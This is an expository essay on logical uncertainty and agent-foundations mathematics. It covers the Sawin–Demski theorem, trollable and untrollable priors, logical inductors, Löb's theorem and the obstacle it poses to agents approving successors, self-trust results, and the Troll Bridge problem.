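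Applying Gaifman's condition twice shows the difficulty for arithmetic. Suppose P satisfies the condition for every property and gives probability 1 to every correct finite calculation. If a machine runs forever, "still running after n steps" has probability 1 for every n, so "never halts" also has probability 1. If the machine halts, "never halts" has probability 0. P therefore gives the correct probability to "never halts" for every machine.

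If a program halts on every input, each claim that it halts on a particular input has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the claim that it halts on all of them also has probability 1. If the program runs forever on some input, the claim that it always halts has probability 0. So P assigns the correct probability to every claim that a program always halts.

No program can compute estimates that converge to P. If one could, an agent could guess "halts on every input" whenever the estimate was above 1/2, and it would eventually settle on the right answer for every program. No program can do this, for the reason given earlier.

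### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A program can easily satisfy Gaifman's condition if the condition is applied only to claims that a machine never halts. For example, an agent can give "M never halts" probability 1 until M halts, and probability 0 afterwards. In the limit, its probability is correct for every machine.

At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski, then at the University of Southern California, proved a limit on computable reasoners. According to MIRI's *New report*, if such a reasoner converges to probability 1 on true claims that a program never halts, and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true claims that a program halts on every input. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

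We can prove a version of this from four assumptions:

- A program can compute the agent's probability for any sentence on any day.
- The agent's probability for each sentence converges.
- The limit is 1 for every true never-halts claim.
- If two sentences contradict each other, their limits add up to at most 1.

Let W be a program that takes an input k, which can be 1, 2, 3 and so on. It computes the agent's probability for the sentence "W halts on every input" on day k + 1, day k + 2 and each later day, and halts if it finds a probability below 1/k. (Like the program H earlier, W has access to its own text.)

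Suppose W runs forever on some input k. Then the agent's probability for "W halts on every input" never falls below 1/k after day k, so its limit is at least 1/k. But "W runs forever on input k" is a true never-halts claim, so the agent's probability for it tends to 1. The two claims cannot both be true, so the probability for "W halts on every input" must tend to 0. This contradicts the lower bound of 1/k, so W halts on every input.

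Therefore, for every k, the agent's probability for "W halts on every input" is below 1/k on some day after day k. Since this probability converges, its limit is 0, so the agent ends up certain that a true sentence is false. The sentence is fairly short, because W only has to contain the agent's program and a few extra instructions.

If the agent accepts the result of every finished run, it will also become certain that W halts on 1, on 2, and so on for every input. Yet it is certain that W fails to halt on at least one input. So it satisfies Gaifman's condition for never-halts claims but violates it for always-halts claims.

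An agent that believes what its theory proves cannot use that theory to discover the mistake. If the theory proved that the agent meets the four assumptions, the argument above could be formalized in the theory to prove that W halts on every input. The agent would then give this sentence a limiting probability of 1, not 0.

The fourth assumption is much weaker than full coherence, which requires the limiting probabilities to obey all the rules of probability and give probability 1 to every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues state that no computable reasoner can be fully coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true never-halts claim. A trusting agent must therefore break some rule of probability in the limit, besides being wrong about W.

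### Which side logical inductors take

Logical inductors are computable and fully coherent in the limit, so they cannot become certain of every true claim that a program never halts. They also keep a nonzero probability for every sentence that their theory does not refute, which violates Gaifman's condition.

We can see this by building W from a logical inductor over PA. Suppose W halted on every input. By the same reasoning as before, the inductor's probability for this claim would approach 0. But PA proves only true statements, so it would not refute the claim, and the limit would have to be above 0. W must therefore run forever on some input k, which means that the inductor's probability for "W halts on every input" never falls below 1/k after day k. The inductor therefore never becomes certain that W runs forever on input k, even though it does.

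| | Full Gaifman condition | Trusting agent | Logical inductor over PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting probability that PA's machine never halts | 1 | 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| Limiting probability 0 for some true always-halts claim | no | yes, if it meets the four assumptions | no |
| A program can approximate it | no | yes | yes |

An agent that only wants to know whether single machines halt may prefer the trusting agent's mistake. W is an artificial program that refers to the agent's own probabilities, and the theorem does not show that the agent would be wrong about any always-halts claim that mathematicians already study, such as Goodstein's theorem. The mistake is more serious for an agent that also reasons about whether programs halt on all inputs, because if it gives a true sentence probability 0 and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, it can never raise that probability.

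### How true theorems can mislead

Logical inductors differ from agents that start with fixed probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to each new theorem. The Bayesian approach is more familiar, and Demski wanted a method of this kind partly because an agent that updated differently might want to change its own way of reasoning. But he and Garrabrant found that such a Bayesian agent is "trollable", meaning that for any sentence the axioms don't settle, someone can drive its probability up or down as far and as often as they like by showing the agent true theorems.

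For example, let A be "PA's proof-search machine halts", and suppose the agent gives it a probability of 50%. Let B be the true claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. The agent has not computed the digit, so it gives B a probability of 10%, whether or not A is true. Someone then shows it the theorem "if A, then B". This is a theorem simply because B is one, but the agent has not proved B. It now considers A compatible with only one of the ten possible digits, and not-A with all ten. The odds on A therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:10, which is a probability of about 9%.

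If the agent later learns that the digit is a 7, the probability of A returns to 50%. But the troll can then choose another digit. The agent has learned nothing about the machine that searches for a contradiction in PA, yet its probability that the machine halts keeps changing.

The general proof assumes that a program can compute the agent's probabilities exactly, that they obey the rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and that they are above 0 for every sentence the theory T does not refute. T is consistent and does not settle the sentence A. The troll looks for a theorem B such that P(B given A) is at most 1/2, and shows the agent "if A, then B".

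A together with "if A, then B" amounts to "A and B". If A is false, "if A, then B" is automatically true. The new odds on A are therefore

P(A and B) / P(not-A) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(not-A),

which is at most half the old odds.

The troll can always find such a B. If it couldn't, P(S given A) would be above 1/2 for every theorem S, and below 1/2 for every sentence S that T refutes, because the negation of S is then a theorem. A program could then compute P(S given A) for any sentence S and answer "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would always give an answer, and the answer would be "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refuted sentence.

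No program can answer "yes" or "no" to every sentence and be right about all the sentences that the theory T proves or refutes. Suppose a program J could. Let N be a program that gives J the sentence "N prints 'no'" and prints J's answer. If J answers "yes", N prints "yes", and T can prove from the finished run that N does not print "no", so J should have answered "no". If J answers "no", N prints "no", and T can prove this, so J should have answered "yes". Either way, J is wrong about a sentence that T settles.

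The troll can raise the probability of A by using not-A in place of A. It finds a theorem B whose probability given not-A is at most 1/2, and shows the agent "A or B". This at least halves the odds on not-A, so it at least doubles the odds on A.

After each update, the agent's probabilities still meet all the assumptions, so the troll can repeat either trick. If each theorem exactly halves or doubles the odds, a run from even odds looks like this:

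| Theorems shown so far | Odds on A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 that lowers A | 1:2 | 33% |
| 2 that lower A | 1:4 | 20% |
| 5 that lower A | 1:32 | 3% |
| 10 that lower A | 1:1,024 | 0.1% |
| The same 10, then 10 that raise A | 1:1 | 50% |
| The same 10, then 20 that raise A | 1,024:1 | 99.9% |

The troll can then bring the probability back down, and continue forever without showing the agent anything false.

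It doesn't even have to know the agent's probabilities. Suppose it goes through all the theorems B₁, B₂, B₃, ... and shows the agent "if A, then B₁", "if A, then B₂" and so on. After n of these, the agent has multiplied its original odds on A by

P(B₁ and B₂ and ... and Bₙ, given A).

This number falls to 0 as n grows. If it approached a positive limit c instead, it would be below 2c from some n onwards. Given A and those first n theorems, every other theorem would have a probability above 1/2. A program could use these probabilities to separate theorems from refuted sentences, which is impossible. So an agent cannot protect itself by choosing starting probabilities that make this list of theorems seem likely.

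Even if nobody tries to mislead an agent, its own theorem prover has to find theorems in some order. Two agents with the same starting probabilities agree once they have learned the same finite set of theorems, whatever order they learned them in. But no agent ever finishes learning all the theorems, so its current probability for A depends on which ones it has reached so far, and a bad order can keep that probability swinging forever. A bad order can also mislead the agent about sentences that T does settle, until the agent finds the proof or refutation. Shortly before an agent finds a proof that a machine runs forever, a misleading order could therefore make it almost certain that the machine will halt.

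Logical inductors avoid endless swings, since their prices converge whatever order the theorem prover uses.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski first considered agents that update on the fact that a sentence is provable rather than on the sentence itself, and found that they are trollable too. *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that this left open whether other information could help. Sam Eisenstat then found that a Bayesian agent can avoid being trolled if it also takes into account when it learned each theorem.

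Eisenstat starts from an earlier method of Demski's. The method gives every sentence a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. It draws sentences at random according to their weights, one after another, and redraws any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the endless list of draws. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes Demski's version, which gives a sentence a weight of 2^(−length) and uses a stricter test for contradictions.

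Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the draws as the theorems the agent learns. When the agent sees its nth theorem, it updates on the claim that this theorem was the nth draw. A program can compute the resulting probabilities to any accuracy.

The troll's trick depended on theorems such as "if A, then B" being less likely if A is true. Here, the chance of drawing such a theorem now doesn't depend on whether A will be drawn later, so drawing it is not in itself evidence against A. It affects A only by limiting what can be drawn later. If "not-B" is then drawn before A, A can't be drawn.

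Suppose A and not-A each have a weight of 1%, and no other sentence bears on either. The agent then gives A a probability of 50%. The troll shows the agent several theorems of the form "if A, then B", and the negations of these Bs have a total weight of 8%. Now 1% of the weight would settle A as true and 9% would settle it as false, so the probability of A falls to 10%.

The troll can continue only up to a point. The next draw has at least a 1% chance of being A, unless the theorems so far rule out A by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The same holds for not-A. If T does not settle A, the agent's probability for A therefore stays between 1% and 99%, whatever theorems it sees. In general, it stays between the weight of A and 1 minus the weight of not-A. Starting from even odds, a troll could halve the odds on A at most six times.

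The probabilities also converge. For any sentence A, we can choose a finite set of sentences that includes A and not-A, such that all the sentences outside the set have a tiny total weight compared with A's. The sentences in the set can be labelled true or false in only finitely many ways, so after some time the agent has ruled out every labelling that the theorems will ever rule out. Later theorems can affect A only through sentences outside the set, and the agent will almost certainly draw something that settles A before it draws any of those.

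The agent's limiting probabilities depend on which theorems it eventually sees, not on their order. If it sees all the theorems of PA, these probabilities obey the rules of probability and assign 1 to each theorem. So the first result applies here too. The limiting probability that PA's proof-search machine halts is at least the weight of the sentence stating that it halts, and the agent never becomes certain that the machine runs forever.

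### How much protection this gives

The protection is weak for most sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%. For all the others, the guaranteed range extends below 1% or above 99%, and for almost all of them it allows nearly any swing. Convergence ensures that the swings in each sentence eventually die down, but they may be large for a very long time.

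With weights of 2^(−length), a 20-bit sentence has a weight of about one in a million. The 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF has 430 rules, and just naming the next state in each rule takes about 8 bits. A sentence that lists all these rules and says that the machine halts therefore has a weight below 10^−900, which is too small to give an agent useful protection.

An agent could give more weight to the sentences it cares about, but only to finitely many of them. The choice seems arbitrary when infinitely many sentences, such as Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on, raise essentially the same question. The agent would be well protected on the first few but hardly at all on the rest.

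Eisenstat's agent also starts with a false belief about independent claims. Its draws go on forever and eventually settle every sentence, so it expects to learn whether A is true. If T doesn't settle A, this never happens. The agent also doesn't learn from the kind of theorem it has been seeing. After a million theorems of the form "if A, then B", it still expects the next draw to follow the original weights, so it never recognises a troll, even though its prior helps it resist one.

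Paul Christiano pointed out a further problem with Demski's method of drawing sentences. In Hahn's example, an agent learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 unrelated claims are true. One would expect it to give each claim a probability of about 90%. But the method tosses a fair coin for each claim as it comes up until 10^99 are false, then makes all the rest true. Short claims have the most weight and usually come up early, so they keep a probability of about 50%.

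Eisenstat's prior uses the same kind of draws, so it seems to have the same problem. An agent using this prior that learned that 90% of the machines on a very long list run forever would still give the machines with the shortest descriptions roughly even odds of halting.

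## Whether the agent would endorse its own policy

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of reasoning after considering it. An agent that fails this test and can rewrite its own program may soon abandon its policy on undecided machines, however sensible the policy is.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust similarly. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The other agent may be a successor that the first builds, or the first agent at a later time.

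### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent bets that a machine runs forever only after proving this in its theory T. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, but it will switch the successor on only if T proves that all the successor's bets will be right. So T has to prove, for every machine M, that if T proves that M never halts, then M never halts.

A consistent theory T cannot prove that its proofs of non-halting are always correct. Suppose it could, and let M be a machine that halts at its first step. T proves that M halts, so T would also prove that it has no proof that M never halts. A theory that fails to prove some sentence is consistent, so T would have proved its own consistency, Con(T), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

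Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, generalizes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For any sentence S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. To see why, suppose T proves that conditional, and add not-S to T as an axiom. The new theory proves that T does not prove S. But T proves S exactly if T + not-S is inconsistent, so the new theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the new theory is therefore inconsistent, which means T proves S.

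So unless T already proves that a particular machine never halts, the agent cannot show in advance that a bet on that machine based on T's proofs would be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. It concerns only approval in advance, because the agent can check a successor's proof if the successor shows it before betting. But the agent's later self is also a successor, so the agent cannot prove today that the bets it will make tomorrow will be right.

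Some policies avoid the obstacle. The agent can approve a successor that bets "halts" only after watching a machine stop, because T proves that such a machine halts. It can also approve one that guesses "never halts" and switches if the machine stops. T proves that this successor's final guess is always right, and the proof does not assume that T is sound, so Löb's theorem does not prevent approval. But the agent still has no assurance that any particular guess of "never halts" is right.

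### Each successor weaker than the last

An agent whose theory proves Con(T) can approve a successor that bets on T's proofs that machines never halt, because those proofs are right if T is consistent. Let T₁ be PA + Con(PA), let T₂ be T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can build a successor that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁. If all these theories are consistent, each generation knows less about halting than the one before:

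| Generation | Theory | Proof-search machines it can prove run forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | those of PA, T₁ and T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | those of PA and T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | that of PA |
| 4 | PA | none of these |

The first agent cannot prevent the loss by giving its successor "T₂'s machine never halts" as an extra axiom, because T₂ with that axiom is T₃ again. The fourth agent can still build a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, since PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms, but that successor can prove even less.

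Starting with stronger axioms allows more generations of successors. A theory that combines PA, T₁, T₂ and all the later finite stages proves that each stage is consistent. An agent using it could choose a successor that uses the millionth stage, which allows a million more generations before the successors reach PA. But the agent must pick a finite stage at the first handover, because the combined theory does not prove its own consistency. ZFC does prove that the combined theory is consistent, so an agent using ZFC can approve a successor that uses the combined theory, but not one that uses ZFC. Adding large cardinal axioms to ZFC lets an agent approve a successor that uses ZFC, but still not one that uses the agent's own axioms.

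If a successor also relies on T's proofs when it bets that machines halt, the agent needs a theory that proves T is Σ1-sound. This leads to a similar tower of theories.

The agent could instead limit the length of its successor's proofs. Only finitely many proofs have fewer than a million symbols, so T can prove each of their conclusions, and therefore that every bet based on such a proof will be right. Going through the proofs one by one would take far too long in practice, and each longer limit would require more work.

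*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) traces the obstacle to this difference in length. Its example is a bot that counts as good if it takes a chocolate and accepts only good successors. If the theory could show that a bot with this policy is good, applying the result to a successor that refuses the chocolate would lead to a contradiction by Löb's theorem. That successor corresponds to the machine that halts at its first step. The paper proposes dealing with each successor when it comes along, so that one proof of fixed length does not have to justify later proofs of every length.

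Even if an agent tests successors by some means other than proof, no test that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and nothing else, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. In their example, a program counts as good if it outputs 1 on a certain input, which the agent's current program does not do. They construct a candidate that runs the test on its own code, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. An agent willing to miss some improvements can still avoid bad successors, most simply by rejecting every candidate. Testing programs only up to a time limit makes the test possible, but Moser and colleagues show that a series of accepted changes can then raise the measured score at every step while the true score falls.

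### Believing in soundness outside the theory

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent hold the soundness of its theory T as a belief outside T, instead of trying to prove it. The agent would use this belief only when it applies T's conclusions to the world. It would then accept a proof in T from any source, including a successor, for the same reason it accepts its own proofs.

A commenter objected that this only produces a larger system, made up of T and the belief that T is sound. The agent can trust others that use T alone, but not others that, like itself, also believe T is sound. The proposal's author replied that the agent needs to trust only the successor's proofs in T, whatever else the successor believes.

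The reply works if the successor does nothing except bet on proofs in T. If the successor also builds further successors, and approves them because it believes that T is sound, the first agent has to trust those approvals too. To do so, it must believe that the larger system is sound, which is the next level of the tower.

In the proposal, the agent also treats soundness as an uncertain hypothesis and tests it against experience. Experience can expose a false theorem that a machine never halts, but not a false theorem that a machine halts, such as the one PA + not-Con(PA) proves.

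### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. If it could, one could write a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a theory could refer to its own probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

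Let P(S) be the agent's probability for S, and suppose the agent's language has a symbol for P. Ideally, the agent would know its own probabilities exactly, so that for all fractions a and b,

a < P(S) < b if and only if P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

No P can satisfy this rule for every sentence. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is below 1, so it is certain of G and P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is below 1, so by the rule P(G) is below 1, which is also a contradiction.

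Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction of the rule: if P(S) lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent's probability were above 30%, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain that the sentence is false. If it were below 30%, the agent would be certain that the sentence is true. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 30%. The agent is certain that it lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but unsure whether it is slightly below 30%.

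*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches a proof that, for any consistent theory T, there is a suitable P that gives every theorem of T probability 1. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute P. Although this approach avoids the obstacle posed by Tarski's theorem, the agent still cannot be certain that it satisfies the rule, because a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflective consistency.

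An agent can know its own probabilities and still make bad decisions. A commenter on the announcement imagined an agent choosing between option B, which pays $5, and option A, which pays $10 unless the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 10%" is true. That wording leads the agent to give the sentence a probability of 10%, so A should be worth $9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The rule then doesn't usefully limit what it believes would happen if it chose A. It may believe that the sentence would probably be true in that case, which makes A look worth less than $5, so it chooses B, as it expected. When the result came out, Yudkowsky noted that nobody had yet worked through whether it lets an agent approve a successor.

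### How a logical inductor trusts its later self

Logical inductors avoid the first of these drawbacks because a program can compute them. They treat sentences about themselves in much the same way. If the sentence for day n is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a self-trust theorem, which applies to any computable rule that assigns each day n a later day f(n), such as 2^n. Roughly, an inductor's probability on day n for a sentence S, conditional on its price for S being above 90 cents on day f(n), is at least about 90%. The error shrinks to 0 as n grows. The inductor need not have computed its later price or the reasons for it.

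To see why this holds, let C be "the price of S on day f(n) will be above 90 cents". Suppose a share of C costs 50 cents today and a share of "S and C" costs 40 cents, so the inductor's probability for S given C is only 80%. A trader sells nine-tenths of a share of C for 45 cents and buys a share of "S and C", which leaves it with 5 cents. If C is false, both holdings are worthless. If C is true, the trader can sell its share for more than 90 cents on day f(n), which covers the 90 cents it owes. It gains at least 5 cents either way, and could repeat this forever if the inductor kept mispricing the shares in this way.

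The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at 90 cents with a gradual one. A sharp rule would fail for the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 80 cents", because supposing that the price will be 80 cents or more makes the sentence false.

The theorem does not conflict with Löb's, because an inductor over PA trusts its later prices without becoming certain that PA is consistent. Neither kind of agent can prove that its axioms are sound, but the inductor can defer to its later self without such a proof.

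An agent that trusts its later self in this way can still be wrong about halting. The theorem applies to an inductor over any consistent theory that can describe computations, including PA + not-Con(PA). That inductor becomes certain that PA's proof-search machine halts and expects its later self to be certain too, so it finds nothing to correct. Reflective consistency therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer true axioms about halting to false ones.

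### What an inductor expects of its final probabilities

The self-trust theorem applies to days that a program can compute, and it does not automatically extend to the limiting probability P∞, which may be impossible to compute. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* gives an example in which trust in P∞ fails.

Suppose we add one instruction to the program of a logical inductor over PA: if anyone finds a contradiction in PA, set every price to 0 forever. If PA is consistent, the instruction never takes effect and the prices are unchanged. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but the added instruction lets it prove that the prices converge whether or not PA is consistent.

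The inductor's price for a trivial theorem such as 0 = 0 approaches $1. But PA proves that the limiting price is $1 if PA is consistent and $0 if it is not. The inductor's expectation of the limiting price therefore approaches its probability that PA is consistent. If that probability is 90%, the inductor's current probability for 0 = 0 is close to 100%, but its expectation of its final probability for 0 = 0 is only about 90%.

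The final probability is 1. The inductor is uncertain of this only because it cannot rule out that PA's proof-search machine halts. For any computable later day, it learns that the machine will not have halted by then, so it does not expect its probability to collapse by that day.

A commenter tried to repair the inductor by changing what happens after a contradiction. The theorem prover would stop following PA and keep adding sentences that are consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with those already on its list, and prices would no longer be set to 0. The commenter argued that PA could then prove that the prices always converge to sensible probabilities for some list of sentences, even if not for PA's theorems. The commenter later found a false step in the argument and suspected that the construction fails. The page leaves open whether any logical inductor over PA has the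 required trust in its limit.

### Endorsing updates and endorsing plans

Demski at first thought that a reflectively consistent agent should learn from proofs by Bayes' rule. When the agent plans for finding a certain proof, it judges each plan by the agent's current probabilities conditional on finding that proof. If it will use different probabilities once it actually finds the proof, it may then prefer a different plan. In that case, the present agent would have a reason to bind or rewrite its later self.

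The discovery that a large class of such Bayesian agents is trollable made this conclusion less attractive. Demski then saw that the argument had confused two conditions. Let P be the agent's present probabilities and Q the ones it will have after seeing evidence E. The agent endorses the update in the Bayesian sense if, for every sentence S,

Q(S) = P(S given E).

For the agent to endorse its later self's plans, it is enough that it would adopt the later probabilities if it learned what they were:

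P(S given that the later probabilities are Q) = Q(S).

For example, suppose an agent assigns 60% probability to "M halts" conditional on finding a certain theorem. After finding the theorem, it will work out the consequences for a day and end up at either 90% or 10%. It puts the odds at five to three in favor of 90%, so the average is 60%. Bayes' rule applied to the theorem alone would give exactly 60%, so the later self will depart from it either way. But if the present agent learned that its later self had reached 90%, it would adopt 90% too and prefer the same plans, so it has no reason to interfere.

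The second condition implies the first if the agent knows exactly how its later self will respond to E. An agent that is uncertain about logic usually does not know this, because its later self will do calculations the agent has not yet done. It can therefore be reflectively consistent without updating on theorems by Bayes' rule, so reflective consistency does not require it to be trollable.

The self-trust theorem gives logical inductors something close to the second condition in the long run. It is weaker in that it covers only the later price of the sentence in question, not everything the later self will believe.

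### Recent theorems about trust

Demski and colleagues prove that certain agents that use updateless decision theory have no reason to rewrite themselves. Under this theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected value. For every policy that involves rewriting the agent, another policy produces the same behaviour without any rewriting, so rewriting is never strictly better.

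Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. Realistic trust has to work when the agent cannot predict what its later self will do. They prove a second theorem for agents that choose one action at a time, but it needs stronger assumptions. In effect, the agent must know or overestimate how good its later choice will be, without knowing which choice it will make. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

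That assumption is demanding for an agent that bets on halting, because the value of a later bet may depend on a proof the agent has not found or on a machine whose halting T cannot settle. Demski and colleagues want to replace the assumption with something like logical induction, but an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent should not let them fix its later actions. They describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that interprets an inductor's price changes as Bayesian updates, and they conjecture that a version with further conditions would give a more realistic theorem.

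*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends this work to an agent that can make errors. Suppose the agent overvalues rewriting itself only because it misjudges its later choices. If these errors shrink to 0 on average as it learns, so does the apparent advantage of rewriting. The argument still needs either conditions on how the agent's choices in different situations are related or a requirement that the agent explore.

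### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a decision in which the possibility that an agent's own axioms are inconsistent determines what it does. All the results are Eisenstat's. An agent that reasons in PA can stay where it is, for 0 points, or cross a bridge. Crossing gives 10 points if PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So the bridge is safe if and only if PA's proof-search machine never halts.

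The agent looks for proofs of what each action would give, and takes the action with the best proven result. It crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing gives 10 or 0 points. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent must also have found a proof that crossing gives 10 or 0. PA can prove from the finished run that the agent crossed, so PA proves two different scores for the same crossing and is inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does give −10.

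This argument shows, within PA, that if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10. The agent finds this proof and stays.

The agent stays because it has concluded that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as though crossing could make PA inconsistent. This is much stranger than staying because it cannot prove that the bridge is safe, which would be understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs.

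An agent that uses probabilities would value crossing at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points if it gave Con(PA) a probability of 90% regardless of what it did. But *Troll Bridge* gives a version of the problem that stops such agents too. The agent in this version takes the action with the higher expected score and stays if there is a tie, except that it takes any action to which it gives probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that exception.

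Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing gives −10, and crosses anyway. It cannot have crossed because crossing had the higher expected score, since staying gives 0. So it crossed because of the exception, and the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing gives −10, so the agent stays. It would stay even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed and never weighs the risk.

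The exception, known as the chicken rule, stops an agent from rejecting an action merely because it has proved that it won't take it. Once an agent has proved that it will not cross, it can prove that crossing would lead to anything, including disaster. Under the chicken rule, proving that it will not cross would make the agent cross, so a consistent agent never finds such a proof. Removing the rule would make bad proofs of this kind much more common, although the agent cannot cross the troll's bridge while the rule is in place.

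Experience does not solve the problem either. An agent based on a logical inductor can face a series of bridges where it sometimes chooses at random in order to learn, and where the troll also punishes random crossings. According to *Troll Bridge*, the agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points per crossing, until it notices the proof and stops crossing.

One objection is that a real agent can find only short proofs, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to a search with a length limit. A version by Andrew Critch does apply, but the proof it yields may be longer than the one it starts from. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the size of this increase as an open problem. The answer would help show how far an agent has to search before it finds arguments like the troll's.

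People also disagree about whether the agent's reasoning is wrong. In one commenter's summary, if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That means I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and had better not cross. The reply was that an agent should work out what an action would lead to before assuming that only a broken agent would take it. A chess player who assumed that a move was insane, and so expected to play badly after it, might reject a good move for that reason alone.

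An agent that adopts Con(PA) as an axiom can cross the first bridge, because PA + Con(PA) proves that crossing gives 10 points. But if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent's own theory is inconsistent, the same argument works in PA + Con(PA), and the agent again does not cross.
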